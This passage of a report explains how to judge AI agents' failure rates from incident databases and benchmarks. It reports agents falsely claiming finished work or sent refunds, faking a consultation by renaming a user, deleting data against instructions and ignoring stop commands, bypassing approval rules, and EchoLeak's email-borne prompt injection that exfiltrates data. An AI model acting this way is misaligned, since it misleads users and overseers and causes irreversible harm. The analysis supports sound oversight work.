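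Companies sometimes withdraw an agent or bring back human staff, which suggests that they have seen problems in their own data, but their reasons are often unclear. Goldman quotes Amiram Shachar, the head of a security company, who attributed a reversal at the payments company Klarna in February 2025 to complaints about its chatbot's false statements. But Shachar did not work for Klarna, and a company might also reverse a decision because of costs or bad publicity. DPD disabled its chatbot after the insults had spread on X, so that decision is weak evidence of how often the agent ordinarily failed. A company that quietly sends difficult cases back to staff may have better evidence of failure that never becomes public.

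### Simulated customers

Simulated tests don't depend on anyone reporting failures, because the testers know the right outcome in advance and count every attempt. In *tau-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues gave agents a written policy and tools for changing records at an imaginary shop and airline. A language model played the customer, following hidden instructions about what the customer wanted. At the end, a program checked whether the database was in the correct state and whether the agent had given any required information.

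This method detects the failures that customers tend to miss. If the agent says it cancelled a booking but didn't, the booking is still in the database. If it wrongly refuses an exchange, the order is unchanged when it should have changed. But a rude reply that leaves the database correct would usually pass.

Yao and colleagues also measured reliability by repeating each task. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts, independently each time, has only a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt. In the shop, it had less than a 25 per cent chance of completing the same task all eight times. Two customers with the same request could therefore get different outcomes.

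These scores are old, and scores have since risen fast. *Tau2-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose simulated customers must do part of the work themselves, such as changing a setting on the phone. No model in the original paper scored above 49 per cent on this part. About two months later, OpenAI reported 97 per cent for GPT-5. A buyer should therefore disregard scores for any model other than the one she would use. Even a near-perfect score doesn't mean that an agent will rarely fail at her company, whose policies may be longer, out of date or contradictory, as Air Canada's website was.

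*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Salesforce, covers 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and pricing. The leading agents completed about 58 per cent of tasks when they received all the information at once, and about 35 per cent when they had to ask for missing details over several messages. Customers seldom put everything the agent needs in their first message. On their own, the agents almost never recognised requests for confidential information. Instructions to protect it helped, but often made the agents worse at their tasks. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the difference between the 58 and 35 per cent scores is probably more useful now than either score.

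Simulated customers may explain themselves more clearly than an upset person would, and they don't give up after ten minutes, as a real customer might. Tests that use them also usually end when the agent transfers the customer to a person, so they don't measure whether anyone answers.

### Searching for the failures of one agent

Suppose the manager is considering a particular agent for her company's customers. She could search in this order:

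1. List the names under which the failures might appear: the vendor, the product, the companies that already use it, and any name the agent signs, such as "Sam". Note when each company introduced it.
2. Search the incident databases for all of these names. In the OECD's monitor, the business-function label "Citizen/customer service" helps to find entries that don't mention an agent. Read the reports themselves, since the label may describe the insult and omit the failed transfer.
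3. Search tribunal decisions, ombudsman rulings and regulators' complaints for the companies that use the agent. Search for symptoms as well as for "chatbot", and compare the months before and after its introduction.
4. Ask two or three of those companies what they have changed since the launch, which requests they now send to staff, and why.
5. Test the agent on her own company's policy, with each request repeated at least eight times. Include requests that it should refuse, changes that must appear in the account, and customers who ask for a person. Check the account afterwards and not just the reply.
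6. Before a full launch, run a trial and have staff compare a random sample of conversations with the policy and the account records. If they find no errors in 300 conversations, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent.

If the first three steps reveal no failures, that is only weak evidence in the agent's favour, and the trial deserves much more weight. At 10,000 conversations a month, an error rate just under 1 per cent would leave almost 100 customers with a wrong answer or a wrong account, so she should decide in advance how the company will find those customers and correct the errors.

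## Finding the failures of browsing, office and operations agents

Browsing and office agents work for the person who gives the instruction, and operations agents work for the organisation that runs them. Someone therefore has a reason to check the work and the means to do it, which a support agent's customers often lack. But people delegate these tasks so they don't have to watch, and they tend to learn of a mistake from its effects, some of which are much easier to notice than others.

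| Kind of agent | Failure that soon comes to light | Failure that can stay hidden | Who could find the hidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | A purchase nobody asked for | A ticket that costs more than the cheapest on offer | The user, by repeating the search |
| Office | A folder missing from the desktop | An important email filed where nobody looks | The user, or the sender who gets no answer |
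| Operations | A service that stops working | Needless repair visits that look like normal costs | Staff who compare the visits with the faults |

### The eggs that Operator bought

In early 2025 OpenAI offered a browsing agent called Operator to subscribers who paid $200 a month. It worked in its own web browser, which the user could watch. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tried it for a week and wrote about the results in a piece that the NZ Herald also published.

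Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he did not think about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. Fowler left his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. A tip and four fees brought the total to $31.43, the amount given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator reported a total of $19.68, so Fowler would have had the wrong figure if he had relied on its summary.

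OpenAI told him that Operator should have asked for confirmation before buying anything. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That suggests the safeguard had failed for other people too, though OpenAI did not say how often or whether any of them lost money.

Other mistakes that week set off no alert. Fowler asked for a cheaper internet plan, and Operator reported one at $13 a month. That seemed too low to Fowler, who was paying $68, so he checked the browser window and saw that the plan cost $13 less than his current one. Operator had missed the minus sign. If it had misread the price as $58, he might not have checked. Operator also put a wrong date on a calendar, but the database entry describes only the purchase.

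Sometimes a seller is best placed to notice a failure. Wang and colleagues describe a shopping trial in which Amazon created listings for independent retailers by copying from their websites without their knowledge. Some listings showed prices or stock that did not match the retailer's own site. Shoppers saw listings that looked ordinary, and retailers who did not know about them had no reason to check.

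### What a computer-use score measures

Tests of computer use give agents fixed tasks on a prepared computer and check the results with a program. In the original OSWorld test of 2024, people completed about 72 per cent of the tasks and the best agent about 12 per cent. By September 2025, Anthropic was reporting about 61 per cent for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. The two versions have different tasks, so the drop doesn't mean that agents had got worse.

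A full-completion score counts a task only if the agent meets every requirement, while a partial score gives credit for the requirements it meets. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book an aisle seat on Friday's nine o'clock train with her railcard discount and add the trip to her calendar. A test might check five requirements, namely the day, time, seat, discount and calendar entry. An agent that books Thursday's train but gets everything else right has a partial score of 80 per cent and a full-completion score of zero. The traveller can't use the ticket, so the full-completion score better reflects what she cares about.

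The two scores move further apart as tasks get longer. If an agent has the same chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, its full-completion rates would be as follows:

| Chance of passing each check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 85% | 44% | 20% | 4% |

A full score of about 20 per cent could therefore come from an agent that passes 85 per cent of the checks in ten-check tasks. It could also come from one that does a fifth of the tasks perfectly and passes no checks in the others, which would make its partial score about 20 per cent too. The first agent might be useful to someone who checks and corrects its work, but the second would be useful only to someone who knew which tasks it could do.

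Checks are rarely independent. Reid and colleagues point out that an early error in a long plan compounds over every later step. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file will probably fail all the checks that follow.

Neither score measures harm. An agent that stops and asks for help may get the same zero as one that buys the wrong ticket. A checking program that looks only for the right answer would also pass an agent that found the cheapest eggs and then bought them without permission. Anyone buying an agent should find out whether the test also checks for changes that nobody requested.

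### Office agents: lost photographs and deleted email

The two best-known failures of office agents are both deletions. In the first, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop. According to Wang and colleagues, the user could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The AI Incident Database's title for the case calls the deletion alleged and says the desktop belonged to the user's wife, so the user was not the only person the deletion could harm.

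A family is likely to notice that 15 years of photographs are missing. If the folder had held old invoices, the loss might have gone unnoticed until a tax inspection, and by then the owner might not have connected it with the tidying.

In the second case, the user saw the OpenClaw agent deleting her Gmail messages. She was an alignment director at Meta, whose job was to make AI systems behave as people intend. Her repeated commands from her phone did not stop the agent, so she had to shut down the process from her computer. The deleted messages were permanently lost. Someone who had left the agent running overnight might never have noticed 200 missing messages in a large inbox. Her profession probably also helps explain why the story spread so widely on X.

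Quieter office failures, such as a reply to the wrong person or an error in a spreadsheet, are harder to find in the record, but researchers can test for them directly. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company, including project management, personnel, finance and administration as well as programming. The best agent in a 2025 update fully completed about 30 per cent of the tasks and scored about 39 per cent with partial credit. Half the credit for each task depends on the share of checks passed, and the other half is given only for finishing the task. Under that rule, the agent that booked the wrong train would get 40 per cent instead of 80, so partial scores from tests with different scoring rules may not be comparable.

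Newer models have replaced the ones that got those scores, but two other results may remain useful for longer. The agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks, many of which a person would find easier. One agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to question on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user after that colleague. Anyone who read only its final report could have thought it had asked the right person.

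The manager could run a similar test for her shared inbox. She could copy 1,000 messages into a spare account, ask the agent to archive the newsletters, and compare the account before and after. The comparison would show any messages that the agent deleted or moved by mistake, even if its summary didn't mention them.

### EchoLeak and tests of attacks

Attacks on office agents can be even harder to notice than mistakes. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker would send the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the victim later asked Copilot for help, it would retrieve the email, whose instructions could make it send private data to the attacker. The victim did not have to click on anything in the email. This kind of attack, in which an agent follows instructions in text it reads, is called prompt injection.

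The researchers' paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world exploit", while Kumar and colleagues list it as a demonstration. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the product was real but nobody has documented harm to a customer. The lack of customer reports is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw, because a victim would have seen an ordinary exchange with Copilot. The owner of a deleted folder, by contrast, can at least see that it is gone. Better evidence would have to come from logs of the data Copilot sent out.

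Researchers have built large tests for attacks of this kind. AgentDojo, which Kumar and colleagues describe, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, and checks what has changed in the simulated environment at the end. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases. Kumar and colleagues compared these with their registry and found that the cases covered only three of its twelve surfaces and all needed an attacker. InjecAgent has no counterpart to the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, so an office agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still delete the wrong folder during an ordinary tidy-up.

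### The telecoms bot that sent too many technicians

The telecoms case is a failure of an operations agent, but it is old and poorly documented. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 194* dates it to February 2018 and lists one report, *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020). The report is the database's copy of a blog post by someone who claims to have seen the events up close, and it does not name the company.

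According to the post, an Australian telecommunications company used a bot to handle every fault on its network. The bot ran some checks, then repaired the fault remotely, sent a technician, or passed the case to a human operator. Within a few weeks the company realised that the bot was sending far too many technicians. Some faults needed a person to piece together what had happened, and the bot sent technicians where an operator would have decided otherwise.

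According to the post, the company left the bot running because either all the faults had to go through it or none could, and the staff who would have handled them by hand had already been let go. Another team spent more than a year trying to fix the bot. The alleged cost was about $11 million. Wang and colleagues write that the bot went on sending technicians despite staff attempts to stop it, which could be misread as the bot ignoring commands, as the OpenClaw agent did.

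Without a second source, nobody outside the company can check that figure. The post also contradicts itself about how quickly the company noticed the failure. It first puts the discovery within a few weeks of the launch, but later says that detecting the failure took considerably longer than fixing it. The bot predates agents built on language models and could only choose among three fixed actions. The case shows how an operations failure can look like routine spending, but it can't show how often today's agents make the same mistake.

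Some later cases involve attackers. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that reconciled financial records at a financial services firm. Someone sent it a request that looked like routine administration, and it exported 45,000 customer records. No employee had to approve the export, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left. In another case, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and queued instructions that moved about $106,200 in cryptocurrency out of a wallet before anyone saw them.

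### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Kiro's interruption of an Amazon cloud service in December 2025 counts as a coding failure under the task rule, but it also matters to buyers of operations agents because the damage was to a running service. The Financial Times first reported the interruption in early 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon publicly disputed the report.

GeekWire reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". It also reports Amazon's reply that the cause was user error, namely a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting.

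| Question | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | It was "brief" |
| What did it affect? | A system that customers used | One service, in one of 39 regions |
| What caused it? | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or manual change |
| Was there a second event? | Employees described another disruption involving AI tools | Not in the cloud business; a spokesperson placed it elsewhere in Amazon |

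The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. A Reuters report carried by The Standard gives the location as one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China.

The two accounts of the cause are largely compatible. The permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources explain why the outage began when it did. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. An engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon sells AI tools to its cloud customers, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. The unnamed employees may also have had motives, which outsiders can't check.

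Amazon also said that no customer had contacted it about the 13-hour outage. If so, people who could not open a spending report may have just tried again the next day. Employees told a journalist about the failure, and without them it would probably not have become public.

A second dispute followed in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times saw an internal document that named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and a second version that left this out.

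Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Kumar and colleagues list 36 records in which a person acted on what an AI system had written, as in Amazon's account, and 380 in which the agent itself acted. A shopper who could not check out could not have told which kind of failure had occurred, or whether AI was involved.

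Tests of incident response avoid some of these disputes because the testers cause the fault themselves. In *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), agents had to diagnose and repair faults in running test systems. Agents based on leading models of the time resolved fewer than 15 per cent of the scenarios about keeping services running, though newer models may do much better.

Even a high score would not show how the agent restored the service. Deleting and rebuilding an environment may well clear the fault, and a test that checks only whether the service works at the end would count that as a success. A buyer also needs to know how long the service was down and what data the agent destroyed.

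### Who reported these cases

These cases became public through people who had unusual knowledge, an audience or access to a journalist:

| Case | Who first noticed | How it became public | How well others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user, a journalist | His own column | OpenAI admitted the mistake |
| Claude Cowork | The user, whose occupation Wang and colleagues do not give | An allegation in an incident database | Depends on the user's account |
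| OpenClaw | The user, an alignment director at Meta | Her account spread on social media | Depends mainly on her account |
| EchoLeak | Researchers | A published demonstration | Other specialists could examine the method |
| Telecoms bot | Staff at the company | An insider's blog post two years later | One anonymous company, one source |
| Kiro | Probably Amazon's own staff | Unnamed insiders spoke to a newspaper | Amazon confirmed the outage but disputed the cause |

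In three of the six cases, the person who noticed was clearly a journalist, a researcher or someone who worked in AI. The staff in the telecoms and Kiro cases may well have been technical too, but the sources don't describe their jobs. The Cowork user could have had any background.

Even if these six cases had been drawn at random, three out of six would fit a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. But they are well-known cases, and a journalist or an AI specialist can publicise a case more easily than most people can. The table therefore shows how such failures can reach the public, but not how often they do so by each route.

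Who reported these products' failures also depends on who used them. Few people without a professional interest in AI would have paid $200 a month for Operator in early 2025. People with that interest would therefore have reported many of its failures even if they were no more likely than other users to speak up. A proper check would take 50 or more random incidents involving one kind of agent, record who first noticed each one, and compare those people with the agent's users. It should record who noticed each incident rather than who published it, because journalists will have published almost every case in a database that relies on the press.

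The Cowork and Operator cases also suggest that noticing some of these failures takes no expertise. Anyone can see that a folder of photographs is gone or read an alert from a credit card company. Fowler could report the failure in his column, while most people would probably have complained to OpenAI or asked for a refund.

### Why a test failure rate is not a deployment failure rate

A test can supply a failure rate, but only for its own tasks and conditions. Test designers tend to choose tasks that current agents often fail, because a test that every agent passes can't rank them. Users, by contrast, stop delegating tasks that keep going wrong.

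The mix of tasks alone can change the rate a great deal. In this invented example, a browsing agent is equally reliable at each task in the test and in real use:

| Task | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a price or a time | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Booking across several websites | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| All tasks | | 32.5% fail | 10.5% fail |

If the users also caught and corrected two thirds of the failures, only 3.5 per cent of tasks would still end badly. Real use can also be harder than the test. Websites change their layout, users leave out details, and an agent may have access to saved credit cards that no test account contains. The manager can weight the test results to match her own mix of tasks, but she can't correct for the other differences without a trial.

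Test results from another organisation are still useful where public reports are scarce. They allow a fair comparison of two agents on the same tasks. They also reveal mistakes that no user would have noticed, such as a misread price or a message in the wrong folder. If an agent often makes such mistakes in a test that resembles the manager's work, the absence of public complaints should not reassure her.

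Tests are much worse at finding rare disasters. Suppose an office agent deletes an important folder once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 200 tasks has a 2 per cent chance of catching it. If 1,000 people each give the agent ten tasks a week, it will delete about one important folder a week, and eventually someone may write about it. Incident reports are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. For example, since one family lost its photographs, testers have good reason to put a folder of old pictures on a test desktop, ask the agent to tidy up, and repeat the task many times with different files and instructions.

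## Deciding which lessons from coding agents carry over

A coding failure is relevant to another kind of agent if the same causes are present there. To find out, the manager can split the failure into four parts and compare each with the agent she is considering:

| Part | Question about the coding failure | Question about the agent being judged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | What did the model do wrong? | Does this agent use the same model or a similar one, and could its work lead to the same behaviour? |
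| Permissions | Which tools, accounts and data made the damage possible? | What could this agent damage with its own access? |
| Reversibility | Could anyone undo the action? | Could anyone undo the equivalent action? |
| Checking | Who or what was in a position to catch the mistake? | Who or what would catch it here? |

The model's behaviour is the part most likely to carry over, because companies often build different products on the same model. The other parts depend mostly on how a company sets up the agent. OpenAI's Operator could buy eggs because it had access to a saved credit card. With no way to pay, the same model could only have listed prices. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently at the same task in different set-ups, but they compared published reports of incidents and did not test this by running one model in several set-ups.

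Most failures have more than one cause. Telukunta and colleagues looked for the causes of 62 incidents at four levels: the individual agent, interactions between agents, human supervision, and day-to-day operations such as monitoring and rollback. They found causes at more than one level in 51 incidents (82 per cent). Of the 52 incidents they attributed mainly to the individual agent, 36 also involved supervision and 43 involved operations. The four levels come from the researchers' own theory, and AI models did the first round of sorting, so the exact figures are debatable.

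Public reports often leave some of the four parts blank. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues list the agent's access to tools as unknown for all 487 records. They also had too little information about authority and reversibility to analyse either. The manager should write "unknown" for any missing part rather than guess, because a guess about permissions can reverse the conclusion.

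### A destructive action against instructions

The Replit agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze is a good first case:

| Part | Replit's agent | An inbox agent | A refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Ran destructive commands despite an instruction | Could ignore "don't delete anything" | Could ignore a refund limit |
| Permissions | Could change live data | Can often delete and send messages | Can pay out money, but may have no tool for deleting anything |
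| Reversibility | The owner restored the data | A message may be recoverable from the bin, but nobody can unsend an email that someone has read | The company may not get the money back |
| Checking | The owner noticed the next day | The user may not miss the message | An overpaid customer has little reason to complain |

The behaviour carries over to both agents. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. If a refund agent's £100 limit appears only in its prompt, the Replit case applies directly. If the payment system rejects larger sums, much of the danger disappears, although the agent might still refund £300 in three payments of £100 unless the limit applies to the whole order.

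This kind of failure doesn't require a malicious user either. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents in simulated software projects, includes tasks in which the user makes a harmless request with no attacker involved. The agents still caused harm in 68.3 per cent of these runs. The test is designed to find unsafe actions, so the figure doesn't show how often agents do harm in ordinary use. But it does show why a buyer needs more than evidence that a model refuses harmful requests. A request to tidy an inbox, for example, is harmless, but an agent can do harm in carrying it out.

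A single command may determine whether anyone can undo an agent's damage. When Google's Antigravity erased a user's drive, its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The manager could let an inbox agent move messages to the bin but not empty it. The agent might still ignore her instructions, but she would have time to restore the messages.

### A false report that the work is done

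Coding agents sometimes claim to have done work they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this by asking agents to review sets of files. They tested 12 models on five tasks, three involving code and the other two involving planning documents and mathematical proofs. They counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the model.

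The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed in its final report to have done a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32 per cent.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all agents, because they designed the tasks to require thorough work. They suggest that training may be partly to blame, since the people or programs that grade a model may reward a convincing report when they can't check the work behind it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and trained it to report when it could not do a task. The newer GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested still gave misleading reports in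 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs. The researchers did not test whether training causes the problem. If it does, the same model would probably also give misleading reports when used as an inbox or refund agent.

There is more direct evidence for refunds. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, in which eight families of models took part. Among the conversations in which the agent failed, the shares that ended with a false claim of success were:

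| Simulated company | Failed conversations | Share ending with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% |
| Telephone company | 442 | 3% |

For the airline and the shop, this means about one in ten of all conversations, including the successful ones, ended with a false claim. In one, the agent told the customer that a $686 refund had gone to her card, but the database had no record of it.

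The telephone company's simulated customers could check the state of the service themselves, which may explain the much lower figure there. Advani treats this only as a possibility, because the telephone tasks also differed in other ways and produced just 15 false claims.

Tighter permissions won't stop an agent from making false claims, because it needs no special permission to make them. Checking the agent's claims matters much more. If an agent falsely says that a refund was sent, the customer may wait for it and miss the deadline for disputing the charge.

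Having another AI model read the conversations may not help much. Advani let each method flag 10 per cent of conversations for staff to read. The best AI judge caught 13 per cent of the false claims, while a simple program that looked for patterns of words caught 72 per cent. About half of the conversations the program flagged were fine. The judges were older models, and newer ones may do better. But a company that can compare each promised refund with its payment records doesn't have to rely on the wording.

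### An error that automated tests catch

Suppose a coding agent misplaces a decimal point, so that an online shop would charge £12 for a £120 coat. A test fails, and the agent corrects the code before anyone uses it. If a refund agent makes the same mistake, it sends the customer £12 instead of £120. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the second error reaches someone because no test catches it first.

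In an invented example, a coding agent and a refund agent each make a mistake in 10 per cent of tasks. If tests catch nine in ten of the coding mistakes, 1 per cent of the coding tasks end with an error. If nothing checks the refunds, 10 per cent of them end with an error, ten times the rate for coding, although the agents are equally accurate. A coding agent's good results are therefore partly due to its tests, which a buyer of another agent can't count on having.

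She may be able to build some of the missing checks. A program could compare each refund with the order's price and hold any that don't match. It would be less useful for judging whether a photograph shows a damaged coat or a worn one, so staff would still need to review some of those decisions.

Clear error messages also help. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool failed to return the information agents needed, they made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. They did this mostly when the tool's reply did not indicate an error. Adding one sentence to the prompt to tell agents how to report a failure cut dishonest answers to about a tenth.

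Developers' tools often return an explicit error when a command fails, but a company's payment system may return an empty reply, and its refund agent then has to guess whether the payment went through. The manager can ask the vendor to make the payment system fail during a trial and see what the agent tells the customer.

### Failures that are rare in coding records

Some failures matter a great deal in customer service but seldom arise when a developer works with a coding agent:

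- **Misstated policy.** A coding agent rarely explains an organisation's rules to the public. A support agent does so all day, and customers may act on what it tells them.
- **Confusion about authority.** A developer usually has the right to decide what happens to the code. A support agent takes requests from customers but has to follow the company's rules, and customers may try to talk it out of them. Over three weeks, customers persuaded the Claude agent that ran a vending business to set its prices to zero.
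- **Failed transfer to a person.** A developer can take over the work. A customer has to wait for the company to provide someone who can.

The Carnegie Mellon incidents include failures like these. Wang and colleagues sorted the 695 incidents into twelve failure modes and counted each mode at low and high autonomy. An incident can have several failure modes, so the counts add up to 1,142.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
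|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that it is an AI, or whom it speaks for | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| Limited visibility | The user can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause or restrict it | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Boundary violation | It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | 261 |
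| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| No timely intervention | There is no time to stop a visible failure | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or reach a person fails | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can put the damage right | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Its behaviour moves away from its role over time | 43 | 13 | 56 |
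| Overextension of delegated authority | It uses old permissions for new purposes | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely on it too much | 49 | 5 | 54 |

These figures describe published reports, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from them about how common each failure is. The reports include about six times as many boundary violations as failed interventions or handoffs, but an agent that buys something without permission also makes a better news story than one that leaves a customer waiting for a person.

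The twelve modes don't exactly match the three customer-service failures. Misstated policy has no mode of its own. Wang and colleagues use Cursor's "Sam" as an example of an unclear role, because customers took the invented policy for an official statement. Their example of overextended authority is Amazon's Kiro, which used an engineer's permissions to bypass a rule requiring two people to approve a change. Coding records therefore contain one kind of confusion about authority, but they are much less likely to show what happens when a customer believes an agent can promise her a discount.

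The manager can choose which cases to study by how much autonomy her agent will have. "No timely intervention" accounts for 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22 per cent) but only 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1 per cent). In one of the 54, an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. If her agent will act without approval, she should find out how quickly it could do something irreversible. If it will only answer questions, incidents about unclear roles and sources are probably more relevant.

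Even the full list has gaps. Wang and colleagues found no incidents in which agents acted for parties with conflicting interests, such as a customer's agent arguing with a shop's agent over a refund.

### Tests have a different skew

A manager who relied on published tests in place of incident reports would get a different mix of agents. Kumar and colleagues sorted InjecAgent's 1,054 prompt-injection cases by the kind of agent each case resembles:

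| Kind of agent | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace assistant | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agent | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agent | 186 | 17.6% |

These shares follow from how the designers built the test. They paired each of 17 tools that a user might give an agent with each of 62 attacks, which makes 1,054 combinations. The workplace and browser groups must therefore contain seven tools each, and the coding group three. Four more coding tools would have made the three shares equal, without any change in how agents behave.

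The registry includes 92 failures without an attacker, a type that InjecAgent does not cover. Of these, 82 involved an action by the agent itself, and 77 of those 82 caused actual harm. They include destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked the agent to publish. To test for such failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest changing the agent's workload, permissions or means of recovery without planting any instructions.

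Only 18 of the 210 safety tasks in *Workerville* (2026), or 9 per cent, involve software development, compared with 30 in finance and 28 in the control of devices and robots. None of its 12 categories is specifically for customer service. Even a broad, recent test could therefore include little of the work that matters to someone buying a support agent.

### Running one model on several kinds of work

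Researchers can test more directly whether lessons carry over by giving the same model different kinds of work. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models in seven areas, including code, files and the web. Ten of the models had their lowest safety score on work with files. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best with files, at 86 per cent, and scored 82 per cent on code, while two other models did worst on code. A model's safety score on code is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will handle someone's documents. The areas contained different mixes of risks, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the kind of work itself.

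In *SEABench* (2026), which tests agents that revise their own tools, rules and memory, the type of task made less difference. Agents failed in 47.2 per cent of tasks that involved coordinating things such as travel and household plans, and in 45.6 per cent of computer-use tasks. Failure rates differed more by what the agents revised, at 55.8 per cent for tools and skills and 37.1 per cent for memory. This fits the idea that an agent's set-up can matter more than the type of task.

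Studies of attacks give mixed evidence on whether lessons from coding agents carry over to other agents. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) found that two models resisted all 140 attempts to mislead them in multi-step browser tasks. In coding tasks, attacks succeeded on average about 33 per cent of the time against one of these models and 67 per cent against the other. The attacks differed between the two settings, which may explain some of the gap.

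By contrast, *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a defence that carried over well. The researchers set it up using 55 tasks with files, then tried it in eight other settings, including a database, a discussion site and a shop. Attacks succeeded in 41 to 63 per cent of cases overall without the defence, depending on the model, and in no more than 13.3 per cent in any setting with it. The weaknesses in these settings probably have something in common, since one defence works across so many of them.

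None of these studies compares the same mistake in a coding agent and a refund agent while changing only one of the four parts at a time. An experiment could give the same model a coding task and a refund task, each with and without an automatic check, and count the remaining errors. This would show how much of the difference in errors comes from the checks and how much from the tasks.

### Are coding failures an early sign for other agents?

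There is a good case that lessons from coding agents carry over to other agents. Developers were among the first to use agents heavily, and the same models now run products for other kinds of work. Telukunta and colleagues note that a shared model can cause otherwise unrelated agents to fail in the same way. The best example so far is false claims of success, which turn up in code reviews, document reviews and simulated refunds.

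But a shared model doesn't guarantee shared failures, as Saban's results show. Before other agents come into wide use, model developers may also fix faults that coding agents have exposed, though the GPT-5.6 results are a reason not to assume they will succeed. Coding failures are therefore more useful for identifying what might go wrong with another agent than for estimating how often it will.

The differences in tools, users and checks are a strong reason not to apply coding failure rates to support agents. A support agent that can only look up orders can't delete a database, and a coding record contains little about customers who need to speak to a person. The differences are a weaker reason to disregard coding failures when judging office agents that work directly with files. When Claude Cowork deleted a family's photographs, it was doing the sort of file work that coding agents do every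 day, for someone who may have had no backup. A failure seen in coding can also be more worrying elsewhere, as when an agent issues a wrong refund and no test catches it.

A third view is that the skewed record makes coding agents look worse than they are, since a safer agent can have more reports if its users report more of its failures. Some test results fit this view. In TheAgentCompany, for example, agents did better on programming tasks than on administration and finance tasks.

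However, the documented coding failures are real even if other agents' failures are under-reported. *SABER* and the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues count every run, whether or not anyone complains, and both found frequent problems on demanding tasks. Under-reporting may also make an inbox or refund agent look better than it is. A vendor who blames coding agents' bad reputation on how much developers report should therefore be able to show the manager how often its own agent fails.
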